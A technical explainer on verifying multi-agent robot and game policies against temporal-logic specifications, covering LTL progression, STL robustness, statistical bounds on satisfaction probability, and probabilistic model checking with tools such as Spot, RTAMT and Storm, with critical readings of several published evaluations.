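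- prog(p, ℓ) is true if p is in ℓ and false otherwise.
- prog(¬φ, ℓ) = ¬prog(φ, ℓ).
- prog(φ ∧ ψ, ℓ) = prog(φ, ℓ) ∧ prog(ψ, ℓ).
- prog(X φ, ℓ) = φ.
- prog(φ U ψ, ℓ) = prog(ψ, ℓ) ∨ (prog(φ, ℓ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

A trace satisfies φ exactly when the trace without its first label satisfies prog(φ, ℓ), where ℓ is that first label.

In the example, the label { } at step 0 makes s false and ¬d true. The until-rule then gives false ∨ (true ∧ ((¬d) U s)), which simplifies to (¬d) U s, so the until-formula is unchanged. F g2 is also unchanged. At step 2, s is true, so the until-formula becomes true and only F g2 remains. F g2 is unchanged at step 3 and becomes true at step 4.

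The formulas that progression can produce here are the original one, (¬d) U s, F g2, true and false, which correspond to the monitor's five states. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes how Spot's tool for LTLf synthesis likewise identifies each automaton state with an LTLf formula. Progression produces only the formulas that the trace leads to, so it can save a lot of work when the full automaton is large.

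Progression depends on good simplification. In *LTL2Action* (2021), the task "go to red, then to green" becomes "go to green" as soon as red holds. Applying the progression rules without simplifying gives F green ∨ F(red ∧ F green). The second part implies the first, so the formula is equivalent to F green. Unless the program makes this simplification, the formula can keep growing as the trace goes on.

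A program that only waits for a formula to become "true" or "false" can also miss an outcome that is already decided. For example, no trace can satisfy F g2 ∧ G ¬g2, but progressing it through the empty label { } always returns the same formula. To detect the violation, the program must separately check whether any trace can still satisfy the remaining formula. Recurrence and persistence formulas never progress to "true" or "false", so rewarding an agent only on "true" limits the method to guarantee properties, as *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) notes. For LTLf, the checker evaluates the remaining formula when the episode ends, so a remaining F g2 is false and a remaining G ¬c is true.

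Progression also works for teams. *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses it in a grid world where several agents jointly make shears. The agents have to collect wood and iron, in either order, and then use a workbench. Once the team has wood, the remaining formula requires iron and then the workbench.

### How close a trajectory came to failing

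The automaton gives the same result whether robot 2 stops in the middle of its goal or one centimetre inside the edge. Signal temporal logic can distinguish these cases. Its propositions are thresholds on real-valued quantities, and a formula's robustness is a number computed from how far each quantity is from its threshold.

| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > c | f(x) − c at step t |
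| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| F[a, b] φ | the largest value of φ from step t + a to t + b |
| G[a, b] φ | the smallest value of φ from step t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a, b] ψ | the largest value, over steps k from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ψ at k and the minimum of φ from t to k − 1 |

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Robustness can therefore be used as a verdict except when it is zero, where the signal may either satisfy or violate the formula.

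Suppose the eight-step trajectory has the following distances in metres. A robot is at its goal if it is less than 0.5 metres from its centre, and the robots must stay more than 0.7 metres apart.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 to its goal | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Robot 2 to its goal | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
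| Between the robots | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The robustness of a visit depends only on the best step. Robot 2 is closest to its goal at step 5, so F g2 has robustness 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For robot 1, F g1 has robustness 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Separation is worst at step 3, when robot 2 passes the switch, so its robustness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The conjunction has robustness 0.1, the smallest of the three values.

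Robot 1 alone determines this score. If robot 2 had stopped at the centre of its goal, F g2 would have risen to 0.5 and the conjunction would have stayed at 0.1. In Paul and colleagues' logic, "for every agent" is also a conjunction over the agents, so a team gets the score of its worst member. A team of ten scores −0.01 whether only one robot or all ten stop a centimetre outside their goals. To tell these teams apart, an engineer has to report each robot's score separately.

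The minimum also compares quantities in different units. If another requirement keeps the battery above 20 per cent and the lowest reading is 25, its robustness is 5, so the distance of 0.1 metres determines the score. In centimetres, the distance would be 10 and the battery would determine the score. Changing units doesn't change the score's sign, but it can change the ranking of trajectories.

Robustness measures how bad a violation is. The requirement that robot 2 be at its goal from step 4 until the end has robustness −0.2, because robot 2 was 0.2 metres outside the goal region at step 6. An engineer who considers this movement a harmless correction can widen the region.

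The robustness value also shows how much measurement error the verdict can withstand. If every value in the formula is off by at most some amount, the robustness is off by at most the same amount, because taking a maximum or minimum never enlarges an error. If positions are accurate to 0.05 metres, the distances to the goals are off by at most 0.05 metres and the distance between the robots by at most 0.1 metres, and all three results stay positive.

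Sampling is a bigger problem here. If the steps are one second apart and each robot can drive at 1.2 metres per second, the robots could have been up to 1.2 metres closer between samples than they were at the nearest sample, so the 0.2-metre margin does not show that they stayed 0.7 metres apart. At 20 samples per second, they could have been at most 0.06 metres closer, and a 0.2-metre margin would be enough.

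Time windows that run past the end of the recording need a convention. Paul and colleagues treat F[a, b] as false whenever its window extends beyond the last step, and define G[a, b] φ as ¬F[a, b] ¬φ. On the eight-step trace, this makes F[0, 10] c false whatever happened, so G[0, 10] ¬c is true even if the robots collide at step 3. A planner can avoid this problem by choosing a long enough horizon, but in a checker for recorded logs the convention would hide collisions. Bonakdarpour and colleagues cut the window off at the end of the recording, so a collision at step 3 makes G[0, 10] ¬c false.

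### Smoothed and averaged scores

The exact score depends on one agent at one step, so it gives an optimiser little information. Many tools therefore replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations, some of which can change the verdict on whether the trajectory satisfies the specification.

*Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) uses a common approximation of the maximum of m numbers,

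(1/β) · ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ)),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(m)/β. Suppose robot 2 spends all 200 steps parked two centimetres outside its goal region. The exact robustness of F g2 is −0.02. With β = 10, the approximation adds ln(200)/10 = 0.53, so the smoothed score is 0.51 and the robot appears to have reached its goal comfortably. Getting the right sign takes a β above 265.

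*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) avoids this by using approximations that never exceed the true maximum or minimum. A positive score then guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula, but a trajectory that satisfies it can still get a negative score. *STLCG++* (2025) describes one such approximation of the maximum, a weighted average that gives larger values more weight. For an episode with one step 0.1 metres inside the goal region and 199 steps two metres outside, a temperature parameter of τ = 1 gives a score of about −1.9, even though the robot visited its goal. With τ = 10, the score is about 0.1, which is nearly exact.

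Averaging robustness across agents can hide one agent's failure. If robot 1 scores −0.1 and robot 2 scores 0.3, the average is 0.1, even though robot 1 failed. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* proposes averages because the traditional score depends only on the worst or best value, but an averaged score can show whether a trajectory satisfies the specification only if its definition also preserves the sign. Smoothing and averaging are useful when robustness serves as a training reward, but neither is needed to check a finished trajectory, because the exact score takes hardly any time to compute.

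### Tools and what they accept

The Spot library builds automata from LTL and LTLf formulas, and it also classifies formulas by the Manna and Pnueli hierarchy. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) describes a faster translation for obligation properties, the combinations of safety and guarantee properties that many robot specifications use.

RTAMT is a Python library that checks STL formulas against finished recordings and running systems, in discrete or continuous ("dense") time. Its online monitors accept only formulas with bounded time windows, so they reject F G g2. They accept a version with a deadline and a minimum stay, such as F[0,150] G[0,50] g2, but can take 200 steps to settle it. RTAMT's documentation is partly out of date and still includes installation commands for Python 2.

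| Tool | Accepts | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | LTL and LTLf formulas | Building automata and monitors |
| RTAMT | STL in discrete or dense time, with bounded windows when online | Recordings and running robots |
| PSY-TaLiRo | A Python function that scores a trace, or STL through RTAMT | Testing a system against a specification |
| mstlo | STL formulas, written in Rust or through Python bindings | Running systems with little memory |
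| *STLCG++* | STL formulas | Gradient-based training and optimisation |

PSY-TaLiRo lets users supply a Python function, which is convenient for requirements that STL expresses badly, such as counts over changing groups of robots. But the function then serves as the specification, and users can't classify it or check it for vacuity as they could a formula. mstlo is a young project whose documentation describes version 0.1.0.

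Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020), the developers of RTAMT, compared older tools. AMT 2.0 gives true-or-false verdicts on recorded signals, while S-TaLiRo and Breach compute robustness. Reelay monitors formulas about the past and can produce either kind of result.

A tool's documentation may omit how the tool handles a time window that runs past the end of the trace, or whether it computes exact or smoothed robustness. A user can find out within minutes by running the tool on a few short traces with known answers, such as one that contains a collision and is shorter than the formula's time window.

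## Estimating how often a joint policy satisfies a formula

A checker determines whether a single trajectory satisfies a formula. To estimate the probability that a joint policy satisfies it, an engineer can run many episodes, check each one and calculate the fraction that pass. This method, called *statistical model checking*, requires a simulator or a set of robots that can be reset before each episode, but not the transition probabilities or the network weights.

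### From a count to a bound

Suppose that n independent episodes all use the same joint policy, and that a share p̂ of them satisfies the formula. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that p̂ is far from the true satisfaction probability p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width of a confidence interval,

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

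The interval from p̂ − t to p̂ + t contains p with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, 1,000 episodes give a half-width of 0.043. A half-width of 0.01 requires about 18,400 episodes, because halving the width takes four times as many.

In this formula, the number of episodes does not depend on the number of agents or states. Five robots with ten billion joint positions require no more episodes than two robots with 10,000, although each episode takes longer to simulate.

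In the earlier example, the two robots reached their goals together without a collision in 900 of 1,000 episodes, so the interval runs from 0.857 to 0.943. This confirms a requirement of at least 0.85 and refutes one of at least 0.95, but leaves one of at least 0.90 undecided. Adalat and colleagues stress that such a result is inconclusive, not evidence that the policy misses the threshold. More episodes usually help, because a narrower interval can separate the true probability from the threshold unless both are exactly 0.90.

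The episodes used for the estimate also have to be separate from those used to choose the policy. Suppose an engineer tests 20 versions of a joint policy on 1,000 episodes each, and all of them have a true satisfaction probability of 0.80. The best of the 20 will score about 0.82 by luck. Estimating the probability from another 1,000 episodes of the chosen version removes this bias.

### When no episode fails

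Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the fact that estimates near 0 or 1 vary less. If none of 1,000 episodes contains a collision, it still allows a collision probability of up to 0.043. An exact calculation does much better. A policy with violation probability v produces n clean episodes in a row with probability (1 − v)^n. Setting this equal to δ gives the upper bound

v = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is about 3/n for δ = 0.05. A thousand clean episodes therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a collision occurs in at most 0.3 per cent of episodes.

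A bound of 0.3 per cent may not be low enough, because at that rate a warehouse that runs 10,000 episodes a day would have 30 collisions a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a collision, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A policy that causes a collision in one episode out of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without one.

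An exact interval can be computed for any count. If 817 of 1,000 episodes satisfy the formula, the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.84, while the Hoeffding interval runs from 0.774 to 0.860.

### Stopping early

The 95 per cent guarantee does not cover recomputing the interval every 100 episodes and stopping as soon as its lower end passes the threshold, because every look at the data is another chance of error. A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. The classic example, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, decides between two values of the probability of satisfying the formula, one on each side of the threshold.

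For a threshold of 0.95, the two values could be 0.96 and 0.94. The test starts with a ratio of 1. Every satisfying episode multiplies it by 0.94/0.96, and every violating episode multiplies it by 0.06/0.04. The engineer accepts the policy when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19, which keeps both error rates at about 5 per cent.

A policy that satisfies the formula in every episode passes the sequential test after 140 episodes. One that violates it in half of them usually fails the test within 20. If the true probability of satisfying the formula is 0.96, the test takes roughly 660 episodes on average, about half as many as a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Those error rates aren't guaranteed when the true probability is between 0.94 and 0.96. The test gives only a pass or fail result, without an estimate of the probability.

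### Several agents' formulas together

When each of m agents has its own formula, any of the m intervals can be wrong. If each has an error probability of δ/m, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most δ. The half-width becomes √(ln(2m/δ) / (2n)). Adalat and colleagues point out that the same episodes can be used for all the formulas. The correction is small. With 1,000 episodes, the half-width rises from 0.043 for one formula to 0.047 for two, 0.050 for four and 0.055 for ten.

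These intervals describe each agent separately. Estimating the probability that all of them succeed in the same episode requires evaluating the conjunction of their formulas on each episode and counting the episodes that satisfy it.

### Eight games with an LTLf formula for each agent

Adalat and colleagues apply these bounds to learned policies in eight games from five families. Each agent has an LTLf formula that should hold with at least a specified probability. Episodes last up to 20 steps in the shortest game and up to 1,000 in the longest.

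The comparison covers five types of learner. Two train each agent separately, one by adjusting the policy directly (IPPO) and the other by estimating the value of each action (IQL). Two more add a model of how the other agents respond. The fifth, Nash-Q, computes an equilibrium in every state and finished within the 96-hour limit only in the smallest game. Each learner also has a variant that reuses recorded episodes as if the agent had been at a different stage of its formula.

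Adalat and colleagues trained each learner five times from different random seeds and ran each resulting joint policy for 1,000 episodes. For each game, they selected the learner and agent with the highest average satisfaction, then ran 1,000 new episodes per seed to produce the published figures. In Commons Harvest, the initial training budget equals only about 200 full-length episodes, so the final test used about five times as many.

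The table has one game from each family. The last column counts the agents whose lower bound, corrected for the number of agents, reached the required probability in all five runs.

| Game | Selected agent's formula | Required | Estimate | Averaged 95% interval | Agents passing in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit (classic, two players) | G ¬goal_reached | 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.936–0.993 | 1 of 2 |
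| Coins | (¬other_coin) U own_coin | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.460–0.546 | 2 of 2 |
| Stag Hunt | F(both_stag ∧ X(both_stag ∧ G ¬unmirrored)) | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.957–1.000 | 2 of 2 |
| Commons Harvest | G ¬zapped ∧ F apple | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.774–0.860 | 0 of 4 |
| Territory | (¬claim1) U (claim0 ∧ ¬claim1) | 0.25 | 0.923 | 0.880–0.944 | 1 of 2 |

In Coins, an agent has to collect a coin of its own colour before any of the other colour. The estimate of 0.503 exceeds the required 0.4, but it is weak evidence that the agent has learned the order. If both colours are equally easy to reach, an agent that ignores colour and takes the nearest coin would also succeed about half the time. Testing such an agent would show whether 0.4 is too low.

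Stag Hunt is a game in which two players choose at each of 20 stages between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare. The "sustained stag" formula requires two joint stag hunts in a row, after which the players must always choose the same action. It holds in practically every episode, but it is weaker than its name suggests. Players who switch to hares together after the second stag satisfy it. So do players who fail to coordinate until they hunt stag together in the last two stages, because an LTLf formula requires nothing after the episode ends. If all 1,000 episodes of a run satisfied the formula, the exact bound is 0.997, above the 0.957 in the table.

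In Commons Harvest, four players collect apples and can zap one another. The formula requires the selected player to collect an apple and never be zapped. The estimated probability of satisfying it is 0.817, above the required 0.8, but the averaged lower endpoint is 0.774, so the averaged result does not establish that the requirement holds.

Averaging also hides large differences between the five runs, each of which produced a different joint policy. In three runs, the player's own corrected lower bound reached 0.8, so its estimate was at least 0.85. Since the mean is 0.817, the other two estimates must average at most 0.77. The second player has a required probability of 0.7 and a mean of only 0.608, but it also passes in three runs. Its estimates in those runs were at least 0.75, so the other two average below 0.4.

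The averaged interval is therefore not a 95 per cent interval for any of the five policies. Someone who intends to deploy one of them needs that policy's own interval. Pooling all 5,000 episodes gives a narrower interval for the average of the five probabilities, with a half-width of 0.019, but its lower end, 0.798, is still just below 0.8. For predicting a sixth training run, the sample size is only five, which gives a Hoeffding half-width of 0.61.

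Fresh episodes give an unbiased estimate for the agent selected as best, but that agent's success is little evidence of how the rest of the team performs. All eight selected agents have estimates above their required probabilities, yet of the 20 agents across the eight games, only 11 pass in all five runs, while three pass in some runs and six in none. In the two-player pursuit game, the guard keeps the intruder from the goal in 97.9 per cent of episodes, against a requirement of 10 per cent. The intruder is required to reach the goal without a collision in at least 75 per cent of episodes but does so in only 2 per cent. The other two players in Commons Harvest have estimates below 1 per cent, against requirements of 30 and 20 per cent.

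### Finishing and staying safe in larger teams

An overall success rate can also hide which part of a specification fails. In *Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report results for each part separately, for teams of 8, 16 and 32 simulated vehicles. Each vehicle has the same STL task, such as visiting three regions in a given order, and the team's specification also requires that no two vehicles collide.

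The method has two layers. A neural network plans waypoints for each vehicle, taking the others' positions into account, and a learned controller drives the vehicle to them while avoiding collisions. The comparison method, STLPY, uses the same controller but plans each vehicle's waypoints by mixed-integer optimisation, ignoring the other vehicles. The table gives results for car-like vehicles on two tasks. In "branch", each vehicle must visit the goals of one of two rooms, and in "cover", it must visit three regions in any order.

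| Task | Vehicles | Neural planner: finish / safe / both (%) | STLPY: finish / safe / both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 8 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 85 / 85 |
| Branch | 16 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 53.75 / 52.5 |
| Branch | 32 | 95 / 92.5 / 88.12 | 96 / 20 / 18.12 |
| Cover | 8 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 95 / 97.5 / 95 |
| Cover | 16 | 100 / 96.25 / 96.25 | 78 / 87.5 / 76.25 |
| Cover | 32 | 99 / 85 / 84.38 | 80 / 56.88 / 53.75 |

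On the branch task, STLPY's finish rate barely changes as the team grows, but its safety rate falls from 85 to 20 per cent. Testing only the visitation formulas would make the two planners look equal at 32 vehicles. The neural planner's safety rate also falls faster than its finish rate, most clearly on the cover task.

Eappen and colleagues report an average improvement of 65 per cent in success rate, which matches the average of the 12 ratios between the planners' success rates in their main table. Much of this comes from Branch with 32 vehicles, where the ratio is almost five. The average success rate rises by 24 percentage points, from 67 to 92 per cent. Some of the underlying figures are also uncertain. For a patrol task with 32 vehicles, the main table gives the neural planner a safety rate of 86.25 per cent, but an appendix table gives 100 per cent for the same setting.

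The success rates appear to count vehicles rather than teams. Eappen and colleagues report 30 random starts per experiment, but the 88.12 per cent success rate in the branch task is not a multiple of one thirtieth. It equals 141 out of 160, and every other success rate for 32 vehicles in the main table is also a whole number of 160ths, which would fit five runs of 32 vehicles. If so, 19 vehicles failed in the branch task. If all 19 were in the same run, four of the five teams met the full specification, but if every run had at least one failure, no team did. The vehicle success rate is the same in both cases. Vehicles in the same run are also not independent samples, so a Hoeffding interval with n = 160 would be too narrow. Even 30 independent runs give a half-width of 0.25.

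Two further choices make the tested requirement weaker than it looks. Eappen and colleagues count a vehicle's collisions only until it completes its plan, because finished vehicles tend to block the goal regions. The safety rate therefore measures something closer to (¬collision) W finished than to G ¬collision. The time bounds in the formulas also refer to positions in the waypoint list instead of time steps. A vehicle moves on to the next waypoint only after reaching the current one, so a delayed vehicle can still satisfy a formula with a deadline.

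### What no number of episodes can settle

Every formula tested so far concerns an episode of limited length. Sampling can fail completely for an unbounded property of an unknown system. For example, suppose two Markov chains begin in the same state and leave it with probability p at each step. The first chain moves to the goal and the second to a dead end, and each then stays there forever. The formula F goal has satisfaction probability 1 in the first chain and 0 in the second.

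Either chain stays in its start state for all N steps with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = one in a million and 1,000 episodes of 200 steps each, that probability is 82 per cent. For any N, it approaches 100 per cent as p approaches 0. If only the start state has been observed, a lower bound above 0 on the probability of F goal would be wrong for the second chain, and an upper bound below 1 would be wrong for the first. A method that limits its error to 5 per cent for every p must therefore return the whole interval from 0 to 1.

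Estimation fails in the same way for G ¬dead_end, which also has probability 1 in the first chain and 0 in the second. It fails for persistence too, because a robot that parks at its goal forever and one that drives off with probability one in a million per step look alike for a very long time. A deadline removes this difficulty. Within 200 steps, the first chain reaches the goal with probability 0.0002 and the second with probability 0, so an estimate near zero is right for both.

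Yang and colleagues used this argument for learning in 2021. Their agent has two actions. One can lead to the goal and the other to a dead end, but the agent does not know which is which. Until it has seen one of these transitions, it can only guess. To find a near-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples when p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. Because p is unknown, no fixed number of samples is enough.

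They use this bound to prove that an LTL objective is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") only if a fixed number of initial steps decides it. The theorem concerns finding a good policy, not verifying a fixed one, so it does not directly rule out statistical verification. The two chains do rule it out for unbounded properties, because they contain no choice of action.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

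One option is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous. That is, for every tolerance ε there is a number of steps H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Discounted reward meets this condition. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, everything after step 917 changes the total by less than 0.01. An LTL formula has only the values 0 and 1, so it meets the condition only if some fixed number of initial steps always determines its value.

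The theorem covers several objectives that combine automata or temporal operators with discounting, but these objectives do not measure the satisfaction probability. Suppose that reaching the goal at step t is worth 0.99^t. If p is one in a million, the first of the two chains is worth about 0.0001 and the second is worth 0. The discounted objective is learnable because reaching a goal a million steps away adds almost nothing to its value.

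The other way is to know more about the system. Yang and colleagues (2021) list earlier algorithms that obtain guarantees from a known minimum transition probability, or from a known time by which the system settles into its long-run behaviour. In the two chains, if the minimum probability is known to be 0.001, 2,995 steps in the start state are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the system never leaves it. Yang and colleagues also mention an algorithm with a weaker, best-effort guarantee. Within a time budget, it returns a policy and an error bound, but the bound may be 1, which is uninformative.

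A useful minimum transition probability is hard to find for a team of neural policies, because the probability of a joint step is a product over the agents. If each of ten robots has some action that it takes with probability 0.1, the ten actions occur together with probability one in ten billion. A network that samples its actions may also give some of them a far smaller probability in unexamined states. The minimum is easier to find for deterministic policies in a simulator with known slip probabilities, because it then depends only on the simulator.

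### Starting states, environment and partners

Even a narrow interval applies only to the conditions under which the episodes ran. Adalat and colleagues' guarantee covers one game, one start state, one formula and one joint policy.

If the starting states are random, the estimate is an average over them. Suppose the two robots start face to face in the doorway in 2 per cent of episodes, and always get stuck there. With random starts, the satisfaction probability can be as high as 98 per cent, but it is zero in a building where every shift begins with the robots in that position. Running a separate set of episodes for each type of start reveals such cases, but requires more episodes in total.

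Small changes in the environment can add up over an episode. If the probabilities of the next state change by at most 0.001 in total at each step, an episode of 200 steps unfolds exactly as before with probability at least 0.999^200, or 82 per cent. The satisfaction probability can therefore change by up to 18 percentage points. Larger changes can do more damage. Eappen and colleagues tested a simpler version of their planner, which ignores the other vehicles, on a patrol task with eight car-like vehicles. All eight succeeded, but the success rate fell to 55 per cent when the map had eight obstacles.

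The estimate also depends on an agent's **partners**, because they are part of its environment. In the corridor example, a thousand episodes in which robot 1 goes left and its partner goes right contain no information about a partner that also goes left.

Partners may also change because they keep learning. Adalat and colleagues checked for this by retraining one agent at a time while the others stayed fixed. In Commons Harvest, the agents' gains in satisfaction probability added up to 0.206, so the published estimates might not hold after further training. They measured these gains on only 32 episodes in that game. By their own calculation, the half-width for such a gain with four agents is about 0.56, far too wide to show that a small measured gain is really small.

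## Checking every trajectory of a finite model

*Probabilistic model checking* uses a Markov chain's transition probabilities to compute the probability that a formula is satisfied. The result covers every trajectory the chain can produce, including the infinite ones. The method can therefore distinguish a robot that parks at its goal forever from one that drives off with some tiny probability at each step. If that probability is unknown, no fixed number of episodes is enough to distinguish them, because the robot may not drive off in any of those episodes.

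Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, divide probabilistic model checking into building the model, solving equations on it and extracting diagnostic information. Storm and PRISM are open-source model checkers, and many tools share PRISM's modelling language. Both need a finite set of states and, unlike sampling, a probability for every transition.

### Querying the networks state by state

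A joint policy usually reaches only some of the joint states, and the chain has to contain only those. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained networks to Storm, finds them by exploration. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes the procedure, which works like this:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list and feed it to the policy, which returns an action.
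3. Look up every next state to which this action can lead, and add it to the chain with its probability.
4. Put the new states on the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

When two robots move at the same time, step 2 queries both networks. If both choose to drive forward and each robot independently slips with probability 0.1, the state has four successors, with probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01.

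This check uses only the networks' inputs and outputs, so the networks' size does not limit it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) requires discrete states and actions and a memoryless policy, meaning one that chooses its action from the current state alone.

Storm computes a single probability, accurate up to a small numerical error, which can be compared with any required threshold. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of a policy that meets a required probability of 0.8 for reaching the goal but not one of 0.9. The result has no sampling noise, so small effects are also visible. The sepsis study removes one input feature at a time from a network that recommends treatments, checks the chain again and records how much the survival probability changes.

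### Adding the formula's automaton

The chain records where the robots are, but whether a formula such as (¬d) U s holds also depends on where they have been. The *product* of the chain and the formula's automaton keeps track of both. Each of its states is a pair (x, q) of a joint state x and an automaton state q. The step from (x, q) to (x′, q′) has probability P(x′ | x) if the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads the label of x′, and probability 0 otherwise. The automaton is deterministic, so it adds no randomness. With 10,000 joint positions and the five-state monitor for ((¬d) U s) ∧ F g2, the product has at most 50,000 states. Marzari and colleagues warn that for other formulas the product can be exponentially larger than the original system.

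For a formula such as (¬d) U s, the checker then computes the probability of reaching the automaton's accepting state. Suppose that at each step robot 1 reaches the switch first with probability 0.3, robot 2 enters the doorway first with probability 0.05, and otherwise nothing changes. The satisfaction probability x obeys

x = 0.3 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 + 0.65 · x,

so x = 0.3/0.35, or about 0.857. A real product gives one linear equation for each state. A dead end gives the equation x = x, which any number solves, so the checker first searches the graph for states that cannot reach acceptance and sets their probability to 0.

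Recurrence and persistence depend on where the chain ends up, so no accepting state establishes them as soon as it is reached. A *bottom strongly connected component* (bottom component) is a set of states that can all reach one another and that no transition leaves. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (2024) states that, with probability 1, a finite chain enters a bottom component, stays there and visits each of its states infinitely often. The method relies on this fact. Katoen derives a rule for each property in the lecture notes *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. The probability of recurrence is the probability of reaching a bottom component that contains a goal state, and the probability of persistence is the probability of reaching one that contains only goal states.

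General LTL formulas need a *deterministic Rabin automaton*. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) defines its acceptance condition as a list of pairs of state sets. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. For F G g2, two states are enough, one for "g2 was false at the latest step" and one for "g2 was true". An accepted run visits the first state only finitely often and the second infinitely often. A bottom component of the product is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from the first set and at least one from the second. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) states as a lemma that the satisfaction probability of any LTL formula equals the probability of reaching an accepting bottom component of the product.

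### A robot that leaves its goal once in a thousand steps

Suppose that at each step, robot 2 enters its goal with probability 0.1 if it is away from it, and leaves with probability 0.001 if it is there.

The visitation probability x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.9x, so x = 1. The two states can reach each other, so they form the only bottom component. G F g2 has probability 1 because this component contains the goal, and F G g2 has probability 0 because it also contains the state away from the goal.

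| Quantity, starting away from the goal | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of F g2 | 1 |
| Probability of G F g2 | 1 |
| Probability of F G g2 | 0 |
| Long-run share of time at the goal, 0.1/0.101 | 99.0% |
| Probability that the robot, once there, stays for the next 100 steps, 0.999^100 | 90.5% |
| Probability of F G g2 under LTLf in a 200-step episode | 99.0% |

The last row is the probability that the robot is at its goal at the final step. A test on 200-step episodes would therefore give a persistence rate of about 99 per cent for a robot that is certain to leave again. If the robot's job lasts 100 steps after arrival, the relevant figure is 90.5 per cent rather than zero.

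Persistence depends here on whether a departure is possible, however unlikely. F G g2 has probability 0 even if the departure probability is one in a billion, but if it is exactly zero, the goal becomes a bottom component of its own and F G g2 has probability 1. Omitting a rare transition from the model can therefore reverse the result, and some tools do this by design. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) handles a policy that samples its actions by keeping only the most probable action in each state. If a network at the goal chooses "wait" with probability 0.999 and "drive off" with probability 0.001, the checked chain contains only "wait" and satisfies persistence with probability 1, while the deployed robot, which still samples, satisfies it with probability 0.

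Estimated probabilities cause the same problem. Volk and colleagues describe interval models, in which a transition probability is known only to within a range. If the departure probability lies between 0 and 0.002, the probability of persistence could be 0 or 1, and the data do not determine which. The probability of staying for 100 steps is far less sensitive, lying between 82 and 100 per cent.

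### When the joint state space grows

*An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) reports that a game in which robots collect six flags has about 15,000 states with one robot and about 820 million with three. These counts fit 64 combinations of flags collected by the team, multiplied by about 234 possibilities for each robot. A fourth robot would then bring the total to about 190 billion.

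Exploring only the states that the policies can reach can make the model much smaller. Gross studies games in which agents take turns. A variable in the state records whose turn it is, and a wrapper passes the state to that agent's network. In a game with three agents on a 4 × 4 grid, the chain has 199 states, and Storm computes a collision probability of 0.36 in 47 seconds. For the end of a Pokémon battle, the chain has 6,720 states, while the model with every possible action has 31.5 million and runs out of memory. Checking a whole battle exceeds the 24-hour limit even with the trained policies fixed.

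Gross also checks a betting game with 100 agents, whereas the conventional approach can handle at most 23. The chain for 100 agents has 100 states and 100 transitions, so every state has exactly one successor and the game has only one trajectory. A single simulated episode would have given the same answer. The result shows that the tool can query 100 networks, but it doesn't show that the tool can handle 100 agents whose actions have uncertain effects.

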